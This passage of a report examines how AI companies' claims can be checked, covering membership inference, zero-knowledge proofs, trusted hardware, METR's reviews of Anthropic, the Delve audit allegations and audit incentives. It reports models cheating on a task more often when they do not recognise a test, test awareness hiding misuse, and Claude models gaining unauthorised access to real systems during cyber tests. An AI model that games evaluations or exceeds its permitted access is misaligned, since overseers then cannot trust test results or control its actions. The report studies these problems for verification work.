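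peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how much difference this can make. Claude Fable 5.2 received a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and took it in 34% of runs. When one added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 the rates were 57% and 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but a certifier whose tests were that easy to recognise could miss most of the cheating.

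Recent system cards report that models show awareness of being tested, but don't fully measure its effect. In automated safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that 43% of transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how far to adjust the scores.

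Anthropic ran a more informative experiment on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by suppressing internal signals associated with test awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that system card, the model then cooperated more with human misuse and harmful instructions, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. Ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look more resistant to misuse than it was. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment through queries, because it requires access to the weights.

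Outside evaluators have the same difficulty. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, said low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, because of the model's awareness of being tested. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, a caution that applies to the 0% in its announcement.

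This probably matters less when the chatbot is tested on refund terms, since a wrong answer there is usually a plain mistake. It matters more if the chatbot can issue refunds itself.

### Internal records and staff

Inside the company, a checker can follow several complaints through the incident records and ask each staff member involved separately what they did. Differences between the accounts and the records show where to look further.

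*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers interviews and whistleblower programmes for the much harder problem of checking whether states keep agreements on large-scale AI. It finds that both methods are relatively simple and already in use elsewhere, but that their effectiveness is uncertain. Interviews depend on how well people can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. By the same reasoning, a company would struggle to hide a training programme that used everyone's conversations, because many engineers would know about it, whereas one engineer acting alone could invent the results of a single safety test.

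### What a signature proves

A company can digitally sign a test report, just as it can sign a software bill of materials. The signature protects the report's integrity by making any later change detectable, but it doesn't show that the report is true.

Suppose the chatbot company signs a report that says its chatbot passed 98% of safety tests. The signature would be just as valid if the tests were 50 easy questions, if the company ran them ten times and reported the best score, or if an employee made up the number. A customer who sees "cryptographically signed" next to the score might reasonably think someone had checked it.

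Stronger verification methods link a reported result to a test that was actually run on a particular model, which would expose an invented number. They can't show that the test questions were hard enough. Baker and colleagues make the same point about international rules: even if inspectors confirm that a model scored below some limit on a risk test, someone still has to work out whether that limit addresses the risk.

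### Model weights and membership inference

A checker with a copy of the weights can test a model privately and look for traces of its training data. In membership inference, the checker tries to tell whether a particular document was in that data. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the checker compares the probability the model assigns to the document with the probability another model, trained without the document, would assign.

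*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test. The researchers repeated a stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer publishes its data and training order. The stage covered 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. The original model, trained without these additions, gave them an almost perfect comparison that no real checker would have.

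A test calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of documents outside the training data caught only 3.8% of those the model had seen once in training. About 79% of its flags would be correct if half the suspected documents were in the training data, but only about 30% if one in ten were. More elaborate scoring, with a separate threshold for each type of document, raised the catch rate to 31.4%. Overall, methods without a comparison model did little better than guessing.

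Training a model on some documents also raises the probability it assigns to similar ones. Banaei and colleagues found that research papers they had not added to the training data became more probable, and that this rise was larger than the additional rise from adding a paper. A rise in a paper's probability may therefore show only that the model was trained on similar papers.

Collections provide much better evidence than individual papers. With the ideal comparison model, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. With a more realistic comparison, a publicly released earlier version of the model, the test needed 87 pairs. The test also detected most individual papers once the model had seen them between four and eight times.

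The better methods for testing whether a model trained on a particular document are difficult to apply to commercial models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many comparison models to test one of the strongest attacks, and their largest target had one billion parameters. They note that weaker attacks, which skip this training, are brittle. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the usual error rates are averages and offer no guarantee about any single document. A musician who suspects that a model trained on one song lyric would therefore have little evidence to take to court, while a newspaper with thousands of articles could have a reasonable case.

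### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Few companies will hand over their weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can demonstrate that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *NanoZK* (2026) applies this to a model's answers roughly as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the provider changed them.
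2. For each question, the provider runs the model and records a hash of every layer's output.
3. The provider generates a proof for each layer that its output follows from its input and the committed weights.
4. The customer's software compares the commitment with the announced model's and checks the proofs. It accepts the answer only if every check passes.

Methods such as sumcheck, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains, can keep the proofs short. Much of a model's work is adding up long lists of products. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round the checker sends a random number, and a provider who has cheated is overwhelmingly likely to give an inconsistent reply.

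Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but generating one takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues collected the following figures, which come from different hardware and security settings.

| System | Model | Reported speed of proving |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 174 tokens a minute |
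| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 86 tokens a minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens a second |

The last figure, from the vendor's blog, is much better than the others. Attestable is about 18 times as fast as DeepProve on a model 250 times as large. If other teams can match that speed with the same guarantees, the computation required will no longer be the main objection to proving answers from mid-sized models. Older estimates are out of date. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, but that assumes a separate proof for every token, and newer systems prove the whole answer at once.

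A faster approach is to check only part of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because the provider commits to the whole calculation but opens only a path through it for checking. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals the weights along the path.

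Similar proofs can verify the result of a safety test on a hidden model. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses the type of test and the acceptable scores. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it can't train the model to answer them. The company returns a score with a proof. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

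None of these proofs shows that an answer is correct or that a test was sensible. If a model gives the wrong refund terms, the proof can still be valid.

### Training data and logs

A company could prove each step of training in the same way, but this takes much longer. One system that Xia and colleagues reviewed takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step of fine-tuning, or further training, on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

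Replaying part of the training takes less computation than repeating all of it. In proof-of-learning, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at regular intervals, and logs the data, its order and the settings used between them. It commits to these records in advance. The checker picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. The results only need to match closely, because chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. The checker also confirms that the last checkpoint is the model now in service.

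OLMo 2's developer saved 24 checkpoints during the stage that Banaei and colleagues studied, so replaying one interval would take about 4% of the original computing power. If a developer had used undeclared data in one interval, a checker who replayed three at random would have a 12.5% chance of including it. If the developer had used such data in half the intervals, the chance of including at least one of them would be 89%. Even if the checker replayed an affected interval, a small change in the data could be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between chips.

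Xia and colleagues classify checkpoint replay as a method that takes little computation but gives only statistical evidence. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to detect data and code designed to fool a partial replay. The checker must also see the training data or run the replay on hardware that both sides trust, and a company with private or questionable data has reasons to refuse.

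### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner can't look into. Schnabl and colleagues used one to run an agreed audit on a model that the auditor never sees:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The sealed area starts up from published software, and the chip signs a measurement of what it has loaded.
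3. The company and the auditor check the measurement. The company sends its encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
4. The hardware runs the tests and releases the score, signed together with hashes of the model, code and questions.
5. When a customer later uses the service, another sealed area checks that the model has the audited hash and signs each answer.

This links the audit to the model that customers use, which an ordinary certificate doesn't do. It also prevents honest mistakes, such as a company deploying the wrong version.

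The prototype ran Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, compressed to fit, at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Every 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of this overhead came from using a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs with the same protection to reduce it to about five times. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version, so an audit of one doesn't fully describe the other.

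Everyone involved has to trust the company that makes the hardware, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack sealed areas. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 methods for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial service, but Ansari finds them ready only where the company running the system cooperates. None was adequate against a highly capable state running its own system. That limit would be serious for an AI treaty, but not for a chatbot vendor that wants to prove its honesty to a bank.

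### Claims that something never happened

A checker can verify that a company tested its chatbot by finding one genuine test. To verify that the company never trains on user data, the checker would have to examine every known training run and then establish that there were no others, which is much harder than examining the known ones.

Baker and colleagues divide verification in the same way. Inspectors would check that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, then look for undeclared uses, for example by comparing a data centre's power consumption with the work its owner has declared. Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. But the chatbot company could fine-tune a small model on a single rented GPU, and monitoring power consumption would not reveal it.

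Membership inference can reveal that a model was trained on data its developer denies using, but it can't confirm that a denial is true. If a test misses 96% of the documents a model was trained on, finding none is very weak evidence that there were none. A customer could plant distinctive phrases in many conversations and look for them in later versions of the model, but again, only a positive result would be very informative.

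Narrower claims are easier to check. "The model with this hash was trained only on these datasets" is about one model with a finite training history, and a checker could rerun parts of its training. The company might still have hidden conversations in a dataset with an innocent name, or trained a second model on them. It could make the broader claim that it doesn't train on conversations more believable by not keeping them. A checker would then only need to confirm that the system deletes conversations after a stated period and that nobody copies them first.

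### After an update

A hash or a commitment applies to one set of weights, so the match fails after any retraining, and customers can see that the old audit no longer applies. If the chatbot company instead edits its hidden instructions or the help article on refunds, the weights stay the same, so every hash of the model still matches even though the chatbot may answer differently.

Model names are even less reliable, because a supplier can change a model without renaming it. If the chatbot company built on such a model, its registry entry would stay literally true after the change, but its safety tests would apply to the old version. A useful entry would therefore give the exact version and the date of the last test, and would also cover the instructions and tools around the model.

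### The chatbot's five declarations

The easiest useful check for the chatbot is usually to inspect an ordinary record or make a staged request. Cryptography would help most with verifying the base model, since each answer could come with proof of which model produced it, but the supplier's bill provides a rough check with little effort. If the chatbot handled a million conversations last month and the company paid the named supplier for a thousand, another model probably handled the rest.

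| Claim | Cheapest useful check | Access needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for safety | Match dated test records to the current version and rerun a sample | Internal records and queries | Whether the tests were hard enough, and whether the chatbot behaves the same outside them |
| Does not train on user data | Check what the system deletes and who can copy it, then interview engineers separately | Internal records and staff, at the base model's supplier too | Undeclared copies and training runs |
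| Uses only licensed training data | Compare the full list of datasets with their licences | Training records, including the base model developer's | Whether the list is complete, unless someone replays the training |
| Runs on the named base model | Compare the supplier's bills with the chatbot's traffic | Internal records | Occasional use of another model, or a changed version under the same name |
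| Has an incident process | Send in staged complaints and follow them through the records | Queries and internal records | Whether staff handle serious or embarrassing incidents in the same way |

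## What do outside auditors catch, what do they miss, and who checks them?

Most of the useful checks on the chatbot company would happen inside the company, and the company decides who gets access. An outside auditor can therefore catch only problems that appear in the company's records and that the auditor is willing to report. Two cases from 2026 show how much audits can vary. Anthropic gave an evaluator unusually deep access, and the evaluator reported some findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Customers of Delve, a start-up that helps companies pass security audits, allege that its auditors signed reports without checking anything.

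### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 it reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe.

The October 2026 review dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August with some passages removed, makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that Anthropic doesn't know about. Another is that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

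In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A conclusion based on a model's limits goes out of date quickly, because the developer is working to remove those limits.

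METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if every sentence in the public report was true, a careful reader would have overestimated the monitoring.

But METR had only the internal report to work from. It could compare that report with Anthropic's public statements, but it could not check either against logs or interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues write that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter any conclusion.

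An earlier review caught a plain mistake. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. One such error matters more in a small survey, and METR also objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor.

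On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A certification scheme that recorded only a pass or a fail would have recorded a pass, and nobody would have learned that the company's evidence was inadequate. METR also published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the company claimed before anyone objected.

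### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's next assessment went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside the company between 12 August and 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

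METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure, an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

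These ranges are wide given how much access the auditors had. They could see the data, but nobody had agreed in advance how to measure the speed of research. An auditor who had to decide whether the chatbot company had "tested for safety" would face the same problem.

Access did make it possible to compare Anthropic's public claim with its private estimate. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a true figure above two was plausible. METR used one of the company's leading indicators to calculate an acceleration of 1.97.

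The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not a false declaration. But most people reading "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that one of the company's own indicators stood at 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

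The public can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, since rivals could use a good account of how one laboratory accelerated its research. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on it. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

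METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have read it differently, but they will not see it. For the most important evidence, the public now relies on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is competent and independent.

### A search that missed something

The prospect of an outside check can also make a company examine its own records more closely. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

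Anthropic had found the three incidents by using an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the gap in August, before METR had caught anything, because they had to organize the records to share with METR.

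The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four incidents is only a small test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, which is a good reason to have outsiders repeat part of the second stage on a sample.

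### How independent is METR?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic began the arrangement with METR the next month. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, which removes one of the weaker terms of the October review.

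The comparison with banks drew a fierce reply from SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, whose answer was no. Gyges makes four objections:

- METR has said itself that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.
- METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal.
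- METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a charitable funder whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR but concedes there is no proof.

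The objection about money is the weakest. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used the free access in its autumn assessment mostly to analyse Anthropic's data, and an evaluator has to run a model to examine it. Gyges also wrote before the October and November reviews. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's evidence "far from adequate" or pointed out that its models might have crossed a warning threshold.

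The other objections are stronger. Critical reviews show that METR is willing to disagree in public, but they can't show what it overlooked or chose not to pursue. Six people can't follow everything a company of thousands does, so they must choose where to look, partly on the advice of the staff they are checking. Above all, METR's position depends on Anthropic's continued goodwill. Both sides know this, which could discourage METR from pressing a complaint even if Anthropic never threatened to end the arrangement.

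Gyges argues that METR's ties would probably require it to withdraw from the work if it were held to an accountant's standards. That may be true, but formal independence doesn't guarantee that an auditor will look closely. Delve's accusers say its customers got reports from licensed, formally independent auditors who didn't look closely.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies get through audits such as SOC 2, which accounting firms carry out. In March 2026 an anonymous customer published a long accusation against Delve under the name deepdelver. The accusation is not a finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body.

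The story began with a leak. A few hundred of Delve's clients received an email saying that their confidential audit reports had been exposed in a publicly accessible spreadsheet, and that the reports were fraudulent. Several clients then compared their experiences. deepdelver, in *Delve*, alleges the following:

- Delve supplied clients with ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had never happened, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks.
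- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any independent review took place.
- More than 99% of Delve's clients over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real checks.
- Delve gave each new client a web page listing its security measures before the client had done any work. The page for deepdelver's company listed an attempted break-in by hired testers, which nobody had carried out.

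The accusers also say that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, because auditors reuse standard descriptions, and small software companies tend to buy the same cloud services and adopt the same controls. Identical test results, or conclusions written before the client had submitted its evidence, would be much harder to explain innocently. The auditors' dated working papers could settle the question, because they should show who tested what and when.

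According to deepdelver, Delve denied the allegations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. Deepdelver has an obvious grievance, and readers can't judge the reliability of an anonymous author. But the claims are specific, and other customers could check many of them in their own accounts on the platform.

If the central allegation is true, Delve's clients held self-attestations signed by an accountant. SOC 2 rules already forbid this by requiring auditors to be independent, design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. According to deepdelver, the problem came to light because somebody left a spreadsheet open to the public, not because the rules exposed it.

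The price may also have given customers reason to wonder how much checking it could cover. Delve first asked deepdelver's company for $15,000 for a SOC 2 report. When the company mentioned a competitor, Delve lowered the price to $6,000 and added ISO/IEC 27001 certification and 200 hours of attempted break-ins by testers. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the two audits.

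Delve's customers may not have wanted to question the reports. Deepdelver's company knew Delve's standard policies were inaccurate but adopted them because it had no time to rewrite them. It wanted, and got, a report that would let it sell to larger companies. Those larger companies needed the report to be accurate, but they had no part in choosing the auditor.

The case matters for AI registries even before anyone has established the facts, because a SOC 2 audit is one route to Level 2 of STAR for AI and many developers of AI agents advertise a SOC 2 report. A registry that accepts these reports without checking how the auditors work will pass on any faults in them.

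### When the audited company picks the auditor

An audited company usually wants a clean report, quickly and at a low price. An auditor who finds faults risks losing next year's contract to one who finds none. The customers who would benefit from a strict auditor don't hire the auditor and often never learn which firms were considered. Auditors have reputations to protect, but a wrong report harms an auditor's reputation only if outsiders can discover the error.

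The best evidence on how to change this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law made yearly pollution audits mandatory for plants with a high potential to pollute. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a randomised experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years:

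1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so that the plant could not withhold payment.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. This is known as back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

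At the remaining plants, which kept the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore reported at most about one in eight of the plants that exceeded it.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so this is strong evidence that the incentives had caused the false reports.

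The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. False reports fell far more than pollution did, as one would expect. The regulator learns of a problem from an accurate report, but the plant still has to decide that cleaning up costs less than the likely penalty.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the treated plants had auditors assigned at random, central payment and back-checks all together. A registry that copied only the central payment therefore could not assume it would get the same result. Auditors became more accurate after the bonus began in the second year, but that comparison was not randomised.

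Not everything would carry over to AI. A competent second engineer who puts a probe in the same chimney should get a similar reading. Safety tests on a fixed version of a chatbot are fairly similar, since a second team can run the same questions again. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating is harder to check this way, because competent analysts could reach 1.1 or 2.9 from the same data. Assigning auditors at random would also be difficult for the most advanced models, which few organisations are equipped to assess. It would be much easier for ordinary management-system audits, where dozens of firms offer roughly the same service.

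### Who approves the approvers?

Schemes more often check auditors before they start work, through accreditation and a list of approved assessors. This check depends on the list's operator applying its own requirements, which the US Defense Department did not always do.

The department relies on approved outside firms to assess contractors' security, but it suspended most of this programme in July 2026. In January 2025 its Inspector General published an audit of how these firms had gained approval. The audit found that the department had not effectively implemented the approval process and had no quality-assurance procedure to confirm that each firm had met every requirement before it was authorised to assess contractors.

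The finding shows that a firm's presence on the approved list was weaker evidence of its competence than a contractor would have assumed, but not that any of the firms did poor assessments. It came before the department had made outside certificates a condition of contracts, so officials could fix the process before much depended on it.

Even a well-run approval process can't ensure that auditors report accurately. The Gujarat auditors were qualified and would have passed a check of their qualifications, but the accuracy of their readings depended on whether someone might measure again.

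### American proposals for AI auditors

Lawmakers in the United States have started to ask who may call themselves an AI auditor. In 2025, California legislators considered two bills with different approaches to this question.

SB 813, as introduced, let the state's Attorney General designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. To qualify, a body had to present a plan for keeping the risks of certified models acceptably low. It then had to report each year, and the Attorney General could withdraw the designation, for instance if the body had lost its independence from the AI industry. Certification was voluntary for developers and would give them some legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

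That protection gives developers a strong reason to take part, which voluntary schemes often lack. It also makes a bad certificate more harmful, since a certifier's carelessness could make it harder for an injured person to win compensation. If several bodies compete for developers' business, each has a reason to be slightly easier to satisfy than the others. The Attorney General could counter this by withdrawing designations, but only if the office could tell which bodies were lenient, and for that it would need something like the back-checks in Gujarat.

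The version of AB 1405 before legislators in 2025 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit mandated by state law. The agency would publish information supplied by the auditors, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct to it. Enrolment did not test competence, so this would be another registry built largely on self-declared information. It would still have helped customers in a case like Delve's, because people who suspected an audit firm could have reported it to the agency, which might have noticed several complaints about the same firm.

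Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organisations, private bodies meant to check AI systems on the model that SB 813 proposed. A pilot could show, for example, how often two such bodies disagree about the same system.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. In the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, developers promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and hire outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor".

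The accord goes further than the voluntary commitments of 2023, which had no monitoring. But as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it leaves the most important choices to the companies. It does not say who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by opening its records to a demanding evaluator, or by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls, agreeing on a narrow scope and publishing a favourable report.

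Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain business if the government required accredited auditors. Schellman was also the first firm authorised to audit for AIUC-1, and Desai praises a new service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. The criticism of the accord is still right, and anyone can confirm that the definitions are missing by reading the accord.

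Desai's remedies deserve more caution. They include minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of quality. These would help a buyer compare two audits. But SOC 2 already has qualified auditors and rules on independence, and if the allegations about Delve are true, these safeguards did not stop two firms from approving hundreds of reports without real checks. Desai's list also leaves each developer free to choose and pay its own auditor. Audit firms earn their living from this arrangement, and it produced false readings in Gujarat.

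Independent quality reviews are the most promising item on the list, provided the reviewers repeat some of the auditor's tests. Reviewers who only read the auditor's files will mostly learn whether the files are in order.

Desai describes an evaluator who finds a serious security flaw in a new model. The developer disputes the finding and tries to narrow the scope of the assessment. Desai says the evaluator must be able to stand by the evidence. Under the accord, this evaluator could appeal to the committee of the developer's board. If the committee sided with management, the evaluator could resign, but the public might never learn why unless the contract allowed the evaluator to explain. METR's right to disclose Anthropic's redactions is a modest version of such a term, and companies could easily add a similar term to the contracts they sign this month.

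The timetable makes this harder, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will therefore choose their auditors, and may agree on scope and price, before anyone has settled which standards the auditors should apply.

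## How much checking makes a declaration believable?

Auditors cost money, so a registry that wants people to believe its entries has to decide how many to check, how thoroughly, and what to do when a company fails a check. Simple arithmetic narrows the choice. Numbers below without a source are invented examples.

### What a listing tells a buyer

Suppose 100 companies apply to a registry and 60 of them meet its requirements. The registry lists all 60, but also some of the other 40, because its check misses some false claims. Let *q* be the share of applicants that comply and *f* the share of non-compliant applicants that the registry lists. The chance that a listed company complies is then *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

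If 100 companies apply and 60 of them comply, a weak check that accepts all 60 and 80% of the others produces a list with 32 non-compliant companies. A buyer who picks a company from that list at random has a 65% chance of getting a compliant one, only slightly better than the 60% chance among all applicants. A strict check that lets through only 20% of the non-compliant applicants leaves eight of them on the list and raises the buyer's chance to 88%.

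| Share of applicants that comply | Chance that a listed company complies, weak check (*f* = 0.8) | Same, strict check (*f* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 68% |
| 60% | 65% | 88% |
| 90% | 92% | 98% |

Strict checking matters most when a badge attracts many unreliable companies, as TRUSTe's privacy seal seems to have done.

A Norwegian experiment provides real numbers for the formula, though the rules it covered were mandatory. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) studied firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia and had to follow rules on hazardous substances. The environmental agency randomly chose some firms to audit themselves on a form, while officials visited others and filled in the same form. Violations were recorded at 54% of the visited firms but in only 30% of the self-audits.

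Because the agency chose the groups at random, both should have contained about the same share of violators. If the visits found every violator, 46% of firms complied, yet 70% of the self-audits were clean. So only about 66% of the firms with a clean self-audit (46 out of 70) complied. Telle acknowledges that some of the others may not have understood the rules, but anyone relying on a clean self-audit would still have been wrong about one time in three.

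### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false claim if *B* > *a* × *d* × *L*. Here *B* is the benefit of the claim, *a* the chance of an audit, *d* the share of false claims that an audit detects, and *L* the loss if the company is caught.

Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example could win $50,000 of extra business by declaring safety tests it never ran. The registry audits 5% of its entries and an audit detects 60% of false claims, so the chance of getting caught is 3%. On average, the lie is profitable unless getting caught would cost the company more than about $1.7 million, and many small companies don't have that much to lose.

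Often the only penalty a registry can impose for a false declaration is to remove the entry. The company then loses at most what it gained by lying, so on average it still benefits from the lie unless detection is certain. Most companies don't lie every time they would benefit, and some would find removal very embarrassing. But a registry has to plan for companies that don't mind being removed, and more audits alone won't deter them.

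*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the calculation to repeated audits. In each audit, an auditor inspects *m* of a company's *n* controls and detects a fault in an inspected control with probability *d*. The chance of catching a particular faulty control within *c* audits is 1 − (1 − *dm*/*n*)ᶜ. If the auditor inspects eight of 20 controls per audit and *d* is 0.8, the chance is 32% in one audit and 69% over three.

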